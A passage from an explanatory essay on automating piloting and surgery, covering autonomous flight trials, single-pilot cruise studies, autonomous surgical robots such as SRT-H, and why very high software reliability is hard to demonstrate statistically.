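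Speech is the other part of the job that older computers couldn't do. Controllers talk fast over a noisy radio, to many aircraft on one frequency, and a pilot has to pick out the instructions meant for his own. The American company Merlin Labs has built a system that listens and replies. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a 2026 flight over Rhode Island in the company's Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine turboprop, with a reporter aboard. The system flew from take-off to touchdown in a slight crosswind, took instructions from a mock controller and answered in a synthetic voice, while the test pilot kept his hands off the controls. The pilot still gave spoken approval, saying "Authorize", before the aircraft turned to a new course.

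A misheard instruction can put two aircraft at the same altitude. A person who approves each turn catches the system's mistakes, so the flight doesn't show how often the system would make mistakes without that person. A mock controller also doesn't produce the interruptions and odd requests of a busy radio frequency.

Airlines can also avoid the problem of mishearing by using text messages between controller and cockpit, much as the radio beams avoided the need for vision. Text messages work well for routine instructions in cruise but are too slow when a controller needs an aircraft to turn at once, and they require equipment on the ground as well as in the aircraft.

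### Aircraft with nobody at the controls

The most ambitious flights so far have used the Caravan, which weighs about four tonnes and needs only one pilot in normal use. In November 2023 the Californian company Reliable Robotics flew one for about 12 minutes from Hollister, California, with nobody on board. A pilot supervised from the company's control centre, some 50 miles away. Nobody in the cockpit could have helped, but this was one short flight.

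Joby, another Californian company, has flown much further with a person aboard. In September 2026 its Caravan crossed the United States from California to North Carolina. AirPro News' *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (2026) reports that the flight covered 3,199 miles and that the safety pilot made no control inputs. The planned route had stops at Phoenix, Fort Worth and an Air Force base in South Carolina.

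Joby Aviation's announcement, *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026), states that a remote pilot on the ground was legally in command. This pilot supervised the flight, changed the flight plan when necessary and talked to controllers over the aircraft's own radio. The flight was autonomous in the sense that the machine worked the controls and followed the route by itself, but people still made the decisions, and the flight had two pilots.

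Military exercises gave the same system a more varied test. In 2025 it flew between Hawaiian islands, supervised from a ground station in Guam, more than 3,000 miles away. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes Landmark U.S. Defense Exercise with Autonomous Flight Technology* (2025) reports over 7,000 miles and 40 flight hours. Every flight carried a safety pilot, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* confirms that none had to intervene. This confirmation is useful because most of the other figures come from companies that want to sell the equipment.

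By the start of the 2026 crossing, the aircraft had flown more than 400 times and logged 800 hours of automated flight, as many hours as a busy airliner flies in about three months.

In 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approved Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that can land a small aircraft with passengers when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, flies there, lands and stops the engine.

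The system's first complete use in a real emergency came in December 2025, when a King Air turboprop lost cabin pressure over Colorado and landed itself near Denver. The two pilots aboard were conscious. Their company said they had put on oxygen masks and left the system engaged because of the cloud, ice and mountains around them. The aircraft automatically radioed controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. The system controlled and navigated the aircraft successfully, but its communication with controllers was limited.

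Autoland only has to do better than an aircraft with no one fit to fly it, whereas a machine that replaces an airline crew has to do as well as two healthy pilots.

### When equipment fails

Airliners handle many single failures automatically, but their designers rely on the pilots most when the aircraft is in the worst condition. If the A320's active flight-control computer stops, a standby takes over almost at once, and the crew may feel nothing. After two or three sensor failures, the computers may have no independent measurements left to compare. They then stop their more elaborate calculations, and the control surfaces follow the pilot's stick directly. The 777 has a similar series of simpler modes.

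Relying on pilots to take over from the autopilot can fail. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The startled crew raised the nose until the wings no longer produced enough lift, and they didn't recover. All 228 people aboard died. Supporters of more automation can fairly argue that a person who has watched an autopilot for hours is a poor emergency backup.

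Earlier that year, a US Airways A320 hit a flock of geese after taking off from New York and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The captain, who had about three and a half minutes, considered two airports, judged that he could reach neither and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The flight computers helped keep the aircraft steady, but nobody had programmed them to evaluate a river as a landing site.

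Manufacturers disagree about whether the pilot or the computer should have final authority, even in normal flight. Airbus computers block commands that would take the aircraft beyond set limits of speed, bank or pitch. On the Boeing 777, according to Bartley, the controls become heavier near such a limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can still exceed it.

Spacecraft have operated without people aboard since the 1950s with slower computers than an airliner's, but they have more time to deal with errors. According to Siewiorek and Narasimhan's *Fault-Tolerant Architectures for Space and Avionics Applications*, most spacecraft respond to an error by switching off everything inessential, turning their solar panels to the Sun and waiting while engineers on the ground work out a remedy, which can take days or weeks. An aircraft can't wait for advice, and during take-off or landing it has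 to deal with a problem within milliseconds. Faster chips can help it respond in time, but they don't supply the remedy that engineers work out for a spacecraft.

Merlin's chief executive told CNN that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. Brain had also cited pilots' mistakes as a reason to replace them. The percentage is a weak argument for removing people because it leaves out the faults that pilots noticed and corrected. Those flights land normally and rarely enter the statistics. Comparing a crew with a machine would require knowing how often each fails in the same situations.

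### Letting one pilot sleep

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a much smaller change than Brain's. During the cruise, one pilot would fly alone with the autopilot on for two to two and a half hours at a time while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs). *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) sets out the results of a study that EASA commissioned and the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led.

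Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that a pilot in cruise often has little to do. European rules already let one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, so the proposal extends an existing practice. On long flights, airlines carry additional pilots so that everyone can rest. If two pilots could take turns flying and sleeping, airlines would need fewer pilots.

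Rutten and his colleagues asked whether such a flight would be as safe as one with two pilots awake. They drew on interviews, a survey of European pilots and two experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, and examined the flight scenario by scenario. Some results favoured the proposal. Pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable, and crews who had just ended a rest period handled an engine fire as well as other crews did. But the pilot who had been sleeping was already back in the cockpit when the fire began, and few people took part.

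Other scenarios went less well. In one A350 simulation, a pilot flying alone during a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong diversion airport. The mistake lasted until the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Pilots constantly check each other this way. Aircraft systems can check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could check all tasks and decisions.

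Illness is even harder to detect. In an older experiment, pilots faked subtle incapacitation, and their colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice, with a range from 30 seconds to four minutes. A machine can't rely on a lack of button presses as a sign of illness, because a healthy pilot may press none for a long time in cruise. Cameras that track the eyelids can detect drowsiness, but sunglasses and changing light may defeat them, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to their bodies. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they would notice a problem much later than a colleague in the next seat would, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.

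The sleeping pilot can't take over immediately either. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and most crews in the experiments found it hard to keep the second pilot out of decisions for a fixed recovery time. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to wake, understand the situation and put on a mask. The pilot left alone has problems too. In the fatigue experiment, 80% of crews reported high levels of tiredness during the solo periods, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Healthy pilots also need a toilet a little more than every two hours on average, so a solo period of two and a half hours is often too long.

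Rutten and his colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. They did not conclude that one pilot is unsafe. Manufacturers hadn't given them details of several planned systems, including the one meant to detect an incapacitated pilot, so they couldn't judge whether those systems would work. EASA likewise limits its conclusion to current cockpit designs.

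IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' unions, went further in a paper for the assembly of the UN's aviation agency, arguing that automation can make flying with two pilots safer but can't make up for the absence of one. It doubts that the new risks could ever be reduced to a tolerable level. The simulator results don't show that this is impossible, and the unions have jobs to protect, just as the manufacturers have aircraft to sell. But the unions' list of risks, including workload, fatigue and incapacitation, closely matches what the independent researchers found. The European Cockpit Association, another pilots' group, was more cautious, saying in FLYER that the idea of a single pilot had stalled for the time being.

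Even the savings are uncertain. Assuming that limits on pilots' working hours would not change, Rutten and his colleagues expected no economic benefit. Airlines would pay for new equipment and training and would gain only if regulators also allowed longer shifts.

EASA now wants manufacturers to introduce the new systems in cockpits with two working pilots and collect data on how well the systems perform. Any reduction in crew would have to wait for that evidence. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported in January, five months before the study came out, that EASA had already moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030.

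### The airlines in 2026

Eleven years after Brain's date, no airline carries passengers in airliners without pilots. European rules still require two pilots in commercial aircraft that have jet engines or more than nine passenger seats, and American airlines must also fly with at least two. The closest match to his forecast is in China, where the regulator certified EHang's two-seat electric multicopter in 2023 to carry passengers on short flights with no pilot aboard. EASA is scheduled to decide in 2030, 15 years after Brain expected pilots to start losing their jobs, whether one of two pilots may sleep during the cruise.

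The price competition he described has never begun, because no airline has been allowed to start it. Companies are instead starting with cargo, military transport and small aircraft. Merlin has a contract worth over $100 million to bring its system to the US Air Force's C-130 transport aircraft, and its chief executive describes the work as putting AI alongside human pilots.

Demand for pilots has also remained strong. Boeing estimates that airlines will need more than 600,000 new pilots over the next two decades. The Air Line Pilots Association had 66,000 members when Brain wrote and represented more than 79,000 pilots in 2026, partly because other unions had joined it.

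## Performing surgery

Surgeons steer nearly all the robots that hospitals use for operations. The most common one, the da Vinci, holds a camera and slim instruments that enter the patient through small openings. The surgeon sits at a console, watches the camera picture and moves two hand controls, and the robot's arms copy the movements. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, cite a figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci operations worldwide in 2025. This shows how popular the tool is, but it isn't evidence that machines are learning to perform surgery.

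### What robots may do alone

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues found 49 surgical robots in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records for 2015 to 2023. They graded each by how much it decides and does without the surgeon.

| Level | Name | What the robot does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
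| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Plans a procedure for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4 | High autonomy | Makes its own decisions during the procedure while a surgeon supervises | 0 |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates without a surgeon | 0 |

The Level 3 robots mill bone for knee and hip surgery, position the needle for prostate biopsies, and harvest hair follicles for transplants. Bone suits a robot because it keeps its shape. Once the robot has matched the patient's position to the plan, it can follow a fixed path without interpreting a camera picture, much as an autopilot can follow a runway's radio beams. The AquaBeam, a Level 2 machine, cuts soft tissue, using a jet of water to remove part of the prostate, but it too follows a map completed before cutting starts.

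Reviewers assign different levels of autonomy to the same machines. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a scale that begins at 0, for no autonomy, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (2026) places most commercial systems at level 0. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts bone-milling robots and the lasers that reshape the cornea at level 4. A surgeon approves the plan and watches while the robot carries it out, so the robot is autonomous in that task in the same way as an autopilot.

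The manufacturers of 44 of the 49 robots used a procedure that requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Only 19 robots came with data from clinical tests. Lee and colleagues think this may be adequate as long as a surgeon decides which automated actions the robot performs. A robot at Level 4 or 5 might need premarket approval, the FDA's strictest procedure, which takes far more time and money. Some people also worry that such a robot would be practising medicine, which is more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA.

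### Why tissue is harder than bone

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that computers could already match adults on intelligence tests and at checkers, but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become extremely good at it, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Skills that feel effortless to people can therefore be the hardest to reproduce.

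Moravec explained this in terms of compute. A slow machine could run a checkers program, while sight and movement needed something closer to a whole brain's processing power. A shortage of examples would also explain it. People can write down the rules of checkers, but a surgeon can't fully describe how to pull on a piece of bowel without tearing it, and until recently almost nobody recorded the movement. If Moravec's explanation is right, faster computers would eventually produce machine surgeons, but if examples are what's missing, someone also has to supply the recordings.

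Living tissue makes both problems worse. It stretches and shifts when an instrument touches it, so the robot's actions move its target. It also moves as the patient breathes. Blood can cover the view, and fat and membranes hide the vessels until the surgeon clears them away. Anatomy also differs between individuals. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *ImitateCholec* that they had to exclude about 10% of their commercially supplied pig gallbladders because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the bile duct.

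A programmer can't easily avoid these difficulties with simulation, because a computer can only approximate an organ, whereas it can simulate a game of Go exactly. Yee and colleagues call the transfer of skills from simulated to real soft tissue unreliable, but they also cite a 2025 study in which programs trained in simulation did three of an assistant's jobs in a live animal: holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips.

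### STAR and the sewing of bowel

A team including Axel Krieger, a roboticist now at Johns Hopkins University, developed the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to sew two ends of bowel together, an operation called an anastomosis. In 2022, STAR did this in a pig using keyhole surgery, which is done through small openings (Periop Leader, 2025).

STAR's designers made the bowel easier for a machine to see. People put markers visible in near-infrared light on the tissue, and a special camera combined the markers with a three-dimensional image of the surface. Software then planned where to put the stitches, and hand-written rules determined which step came next. A surgeon supervised. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, robots in early experiments of this kind matched or surpassed experts in precision and consistency.

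The markers did roughly what radio beams do for an airliner. With them, the robot didn't need a program that could interpret an ordinary picture of bowel. They also tied it to one task, because a different operation would have needed new markers, plans and rules. STAR depended on special instruments and a great deal of engineering for each task, and a faster computer would have removed neither requirement.

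### SRT-H and the gallbladder

SRT-H, the system that Krieger's group and its partners published in 2025, uses an ordinary colour camera and a da Vinci. It learns by *imitation learning*, in which a neural network sees recordings of a task and learns to produce the movements that the demonstrator made. The task is the middle part of a gallbladder removal. The surgeon closes the bile duct and an artery with three clips each and cuts both between the clips. The system works as follows:

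1. Two people steered a da Vinci through the clipping and cutting on 34 pig gallbladders and recorded over 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in total. They divided the work into 17 tasks, such as grasping the gallbladder or placing the second clip, and a typical demonstration lasts about four seconds.
2. In more than 5,000 of the demonstrations they began from a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, and showed how to recover.
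3. One network, the planner, looks at the five most recent camera images every three seconds. It issues the next task in words, a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a signal for which of the two to follow.
4. A second network, the controller, receives that instruction together with images from the main camera and from two small cameras on the instruments. It generates about two seconds of movement.

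Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that the system completed the whole sequence on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data, without anyone taking over. All the tests were *ex vivo* (on tissue removed from the body).

The recovery demonstrations matter because errors accumulate. A robot that succeeds at each task 97% of the time, and can't correct itself, will complete 17 in a row only 60% of the time. The group's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier approaching both tubes at once until the planner directs it to only one. The planner chose the right correction only 70% of the time, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. But a wrong correction does little harm if the next one, three seconds later, is right.

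Eight successes are far too few to show that failures are rare, and the conditions were easier than in a real operation. The gallbladders didn't bleed or move with breathing. For the training recordings, people had separated the duct and the artery from the surrounding tissue, which is a delicate part of the real operation, and clamped the duct to stop bile from leaking. During the tests, people loaded the clips and changed the instruments. The robot was about 41% slower than the one surgeon the group compared it with. Krieger said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the group had run it slowly so that they could step in.

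News reports also overstated the qualifications of the people who taught the robot. The Robot Report wrote that it had watched university surgeons. Hansen and colleagues identify the two demonstrators as research assistants without clinical jobs who were trained by a surgical resident. One of them made over 90% of the recordings. This is encouraging for anyone who wants more data, because surgeons' time is expensive.

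Krieger told the programme that the hardest part of the work was the training data. His group had to predict how the robot would fail and then stage each failure by hand. Compute seems to have been a minor concern, because the networks that process the images and instructions are small and freely available, such as the language model DistilBERT.

In the earlier *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, Kim, Zhao and Schmidgall found that the da Vinci measures its joint positions imprecisely, so a network trained on absolute positions often failed. They solved this by training the network on movements relative to the instrument's current position. A surgeon at the console makes the same adjustment without thinking, by watching the screen.

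### From the practice pad to real tissue

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, tested how well a skill carries over to tissue that looks different from the training material. In one task, a da Vinci robot had to pick up a surgical needle. They trained three kinds of network, ACT, π0 and GR00T-H, on demonstrations from a rubbery practice pad. ACT had no earlier training on robot data, π0 had already been trained on many ordinary robot tasks, and GR00T-H on a large collection of surgical robot recordings. They then tried each network 20 times on the pad, on pig liver and gallbladder, and on chicken breast with fake blood.

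| Network | Training demonstrations | Pad | Pig tissue | Chicken and fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 500 on the pad | 17/20 | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| ACT | 1,000 on the pad | 19/20 | 0/20 | 1/20 |
| ACT | 500 on the pad, 500 from surgical videos | 17/20 | 10/20 | 4/20 |
| π0 | 500 on the pad | 12/20 | 2/20 | 1/20 |
| π0 | 1,000 on the pad | 13/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| π0 | 500 on the pad, 500 from surgical videos | 10/20 | 5/20 | 1/20 |
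| GR00T-H | 500 on the pad | 19/20 | 8/20 | 4/20 |
| GR00T-H | 1,000 on the pad | 18/20 | 5/20 | 4/20 |
| GR00T-H | 500 on the pad, 500 from surgical videos | 17/20 | 10/20 | 7/20 |

Doubling the practice on the pad didn't help any of the three networks on real tissue. The small declines could be due to chance, with only 20 trials each, but Chen and colleagues suspect that extra practice fits a network more closely to the pad. Most failures were visual errors. The instrument went to the wrong place or depth, and in a second task, cutting a clipped duct or artery, it sometimes went to the wrong tube.

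The videos helped because they show a variety of real operations. They don't include measurements of the instruments' movements, so the researchers had to estimate them. A program adjusts a three-dimensional model of the instrument until it matches the one in each frame, with an average error of 6 to 10 millimetres. Training on the videos with these rough estimates raised the success rate at picking up the needle from animal tissue by an average of 16.7 percentage points, compared with only 2.5 for the same videos without them.

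On the cutting task, adding videos raised ACT's score on normal pig tissue from 3 out of 20 to 14. But these videos came from the gallbladder recordings used to train SRT-H, which show the same kind of tissue and the same model of robot, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. The needle videos came from other sources, and the best network on the needle task reached 14 out of 20 on pig tissue, even with a separate program supplying the needle's starting position.

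The kind of data mattered more than the amount of computation behind the network. If compute were the limit, the networks with the most training should have had a clear lead. GR00T-H did lead when all three had only pad demonstrations, but its earlier training was on surgical recordings. π0's general training didn't help it here, and it did worse than ACT on the pad as well. Once ACT had the videos, it equalled GR00T-H on pig tissue.

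### Appendix operations in live rabbits

Yee and colleagues moved to live animals in September 2026. They wanted to learn from ordinary keyhole surgery, in which a surgeon holds the instruments directly and no robot records their movements. So they attached a small box of sensors to the shaft of each instrument to measure its angle, its depth and how far its jaws were open. A surgeon then removed the appendix from four rabbits, mostly rehearsing the cut many times before making it. This produced 849 usable demonstrations, totalling 135 minutes.

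A network trained on these recordings controlled two robot arms in four other rabbits. It grasped the appendix, lifted it, brought up the second instrument and cut with an electric current. It completed the job in three of the four, in 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, one arm was in an awkward position at the handover and a safety program stopped it before the network could act, so people finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week, and the researchers found no visible abnormality.

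The surgeon had placed the instruments beforehand and pressed a key to move the network on to each new phase. The researchers had written a program to recognise the phases from the camera picture, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four phases. It had been trained on pictures taken with a different setup and didn't work with the new camera view. A person therefore supplied most of the judgement about what was happening while the network made the movements.

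The computer was fast enough. The network ran on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and usually needed 23.5 of the 200 milliseconds allowed for each step, so a card eight times slower would normally have kept up. The 4090's peak speed is around 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is Moravec's figure for the whole human brain. A faster card would have helped little, because the program had learned from the wrong pictures.

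Yee and colleagues conclude that a network for live tissue has to learn from live tissue, because starting with recordings from dead rabbits made no real difference once they had at least half of the live recordings. But they measured this by how well the network predicted recorded movements, which their own simulator tests had shown to be a poor guide. As they let more of the network adapt to the task, its predictions improved while dangerous pressure or misplacement at the entry point rose from 6% of simulated attempts to 69%.

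Sensor quality had a much clearer effect. In the first version of the box, depth readings arrived about a third of a second later than angle readings. A network trained without correcting the delay lifted the appendix safely in 19% of simulated attempts, compared with 81% with the correction.

### Touch and instruments

None of these three learning systems measures how hard it pushes. SRT-H and the SurgVIL networks work from pictures and an instruction, and the rabbit system adds only the position of its instruments. A sense of touch might prevent some injuries, but none of these studies tested the same network with and without it, so we can't tell whether lacking it limited the systems' performance. Most older da Vincis gave surgeons no sense of touch through the controls either. Surgeons learned to judge force from how tissue stretched on the screen, which suggests that a machine could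 learn much of this from pictures too.

Those operations are also the best support for Moravec's premise that robot bodies are ready and the computer is missing. If a surgeon can remove a gallbladder through a robot's arms, the arms are capable of it. In July 2026, surgeons even removed pigs' gallbladders by remotely operating humanoid robots. This demonstrated the robots' hands and the surgeons' skill, but no program had to decide anything.

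Moravec was largely right that the missing part is what controls the arms, though the arms also have limitations. People still load the clips and swap the instruments, and imprecise joints that a surgeon hardly notices can make a neural network fail. Engineers could address these problems with better sensors and tool changers, which looks easier than teaching a program to recognise a bile duct under fat and blood. In the experiments with learning systems, the control software ran on existing hardware but lacked suitable examples to learn from.

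### Who has the recordings

Hansen and colleagues call the lack of large surgical data sets a "critical barrier" to autonomous surgery. Public data sets of gallbladder operations contain video but not instrument movements. Data sets that include the movements are small or show simple exercises on a table.

If the average da Vinci operation lasts just one hour, surgeons make about three million hours of instrument movements with the robots each year, more than 150,000 times the amount used to train SRT-H. The robots can record these movements as they happen because surgeons control them electronically. But researchers seldom get the recordings, which Chen and colleagues blame on both regulation and the robots' manufacturers. The work on relative movements suggests that the recordings would be usable despite the robots' imprecise joints.

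The shortage is therefore partly legal and commercial, and it could end faster than a hardware trend would suggest. If hospitals and manufacturers opened their archives, compute might become the limit, because training on millions of hours of video takes far more of it than training on 20. Nobody knows how much skill the extra training would add. The pad experiments suggest that the number of hours isn't all that matters, and rare emergencies would still be rare in the archives. In the United States, surgeons did three quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations from 2012 to 2019 without a robot, and those operations left no record of movement. The sensor box is meant to record movement in operations like these.

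### What surgeons and roboticists expect

People who build these systems expect autonomy to arrive one function at a time. In July 2025, Krieger compared this to cars that brake or park by themselves. The FDA had recently approved a camera that follows the operation on its own, and he expected robots that suck away blood or hold tissue "over the next few years". He said only that automating a whole procedure, such as gallbladder removal, was "going to take a while". His group first had to repeat its result in live pigs, then design a first study in people and seek approval for it.

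The camera already replaces a small part of an assistant's work. A surgeon quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *AI is enabling robots to assist in surgery* (2025) said that it "lets us do the surgery alone". *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested general-purpose learning methods on a similar job, following the surgeon's suture, and concluded that such help is feasible. Jeff Jopling, a surgeon who worked on SRT-H, compared the approach to how young surgeons train, mastering different parts of an operation at different rates.

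Brain expected patients, insurers and hospital lawyers to push human surgeons out of the operating room. Krieger says he wants to help surgeons with a growing caseload, always under their supervision, and not to replace them. He needs surgeons' cooperation, so he has reason to say so, but his plans fit the claim because they start with the parts of an operation that a tired surgeon would gladly hand over. Lee and colleagues describe greater autonomy as seemingly inevitable but don't say when it will arrive. None of them gives a year for a machine that performs a complete operation, although AI researchers have been asked for one in surveys.

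Hansen and colleagues justify their work partly by citing a predicted shortage of about 20,000 general surgeons in the United States by 2030. On Krieger's timetable, robots that hold tissue or clear away blood could be in use by then, but a robot that removes a gallbladder by itself would probably come too late to help.

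## Showing that a machine fails rarely enough

A regulator has to know how often a machine would fail over thousands or millions of uses. Eight successful operations out of eight, or one flight across a continent in which the safety pilot never touches the controls, are weak evidence of that rate. Evaluators often grade AI models by the length of task they complete 50% or 80% of the time, but an airliner's systems have to be far more reliable than that.

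### Aviation's target

Aviation regulators sort equipment failures by the harm they would do and set a maximum frequency for each class. The values below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers on showing that an airliner's systems are safe.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
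| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. By the FAA's account, the British regulator reasoned in the 1960s roughly as follows:

1. A severe accident happens about once in a million flight hours.
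2. About 10% of severe accidents come from the aircraft's own systems, so the systems may cause one in 10 million hours.
3. The systems can fail catastrophically in no more than 100 ways. If each way gets an equal share of the allowance, each may happen once in a billion hours.

These were round assumptions rather than measurements. The FAA has kept the resulting limit because aircraft designed with it have proved acceptably safe in service. The limit applies to each catastrophic failure separately, and the FAA doesn't treat it as a goal for the accident rate. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophe.

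The one-in-a-billion requirement seems less extravagant for a fleet than for a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 10%. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so they thought the requirement reasonable.

### What a run of successes proves

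Suppose a machine fails in a fraction *p* of its trials, and one trial doesn't affect the next. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen such a run can work backwards to the failure rates that remain plausible:

1. Find the *p* at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time, by setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
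3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For continuous operation, *n* is the number of hours.

Showing that a machine fails less than once in a billion hours requires three billion hours of operation without a failure. An airliner flies about 3,000 hours a year, so a fleet of 1,000 would take 1,000 years to fly that long.

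| Evidence, supposing nothing failed | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| SRT-H's 8 gallbladders | 31% |
| Airbus's 30 automatic landings | 9.5% |
| Joby's 800 hours of automated flight | 1 in about 270 hours |
| 3 billion flight hours | 1 in a billion hours |

The first two rows use the exact formula because the shortcut is too high when *n* is small (3/8 is 37.5%). None of these figures is an estimate of how often the machine fails. SRT-H might fail once in 1,000 attempts on the same kind of tissue, but eight attempts are too few to distinguish it from a machine that fails three times in ten.

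The test can also reject a machine that is safe enough. A machine that fails once in a billion hours, on average, would be expected to fail three times in the three billion hours, and would have only a 5% chance of not failing at all. To have a 90% chance of passing, a machine would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the target.

A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Engineers would then correct the fault, but the corrected program is not the one they tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a correction can introduce a worse fault, and only another long run without failures can rule this out.

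### Attempts to get more out of testing

Software faults are present from the first day rather than caused by wear, and a program fails when it receives an input that triggers one. Those inputs arrive unpredictably, so a program in use has a failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait would be more than a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

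Testers normally correct faults as they find them, so they could try to save time by fitting a curve to the program's improvement and predicting when it will be good enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The most frequent faults show up first, so each further improvement takes longer. In a control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.7 times as long.

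Redundancy works well for hardware, but how much it helps software depends on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version of the program, the aircraft follows the majority, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the program runs once a second and the versions fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculate that the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If the versions tend to fail together, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

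Experiments give little support for the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. In the best-known experiment, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. They accept that several versions are better than one. The separate teams and processors behind the A320's and 777's computers therefore probably made those aircraft safer, but nobody can calculate by how much, because measuring how often the versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system.

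Past experience adds only limited evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for *t* hours without failure has an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. An observer who wants even odds on a billion hours must therefore watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or start with good reasons to trust it. A developer's record is rarely a strong enough reason. If all eight programs produced by a method have been sufficiently reliable, a similar calculation gives the ninth a 90% chance of being so. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may describe the world incorrectly.

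These arguments concern what anyone can know about a program, and an extremely reliable one may well exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, which engineers could confirm because so many were in use. A large outage still followed in January 1990. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a program gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 months of testing would be enough. An autopilot takes at least ten inputs a second, so the exception doesn't cover it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, but doubts that they always can.

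Engineers can avoid the problem if the rest of the design doesn't depend on near-perfect software. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry cited by Littlewood and Strigini, designers can't claim that safety software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The plant needs separate protection for when the software fails. In an airliner, the pilots provide part of that protection, so the software must be more reliable if they are removed.

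### How flight software gets approved

No one showed by testing that the A320's software fails less than once in a billion hours. The one-in-a-billion limit covers equipment that breaks, and regulators handle software mistakes differently. The aviation industry's software standard, DO-178, sets no failure rate for such mistakes, and its 1985 edition said that methods for estimating one "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the general industrial standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, but acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

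DO-178 instead prescribes how developers must write and check the software. The flare, in which the autopilot slows the descent just before touchdown, shows how this works:

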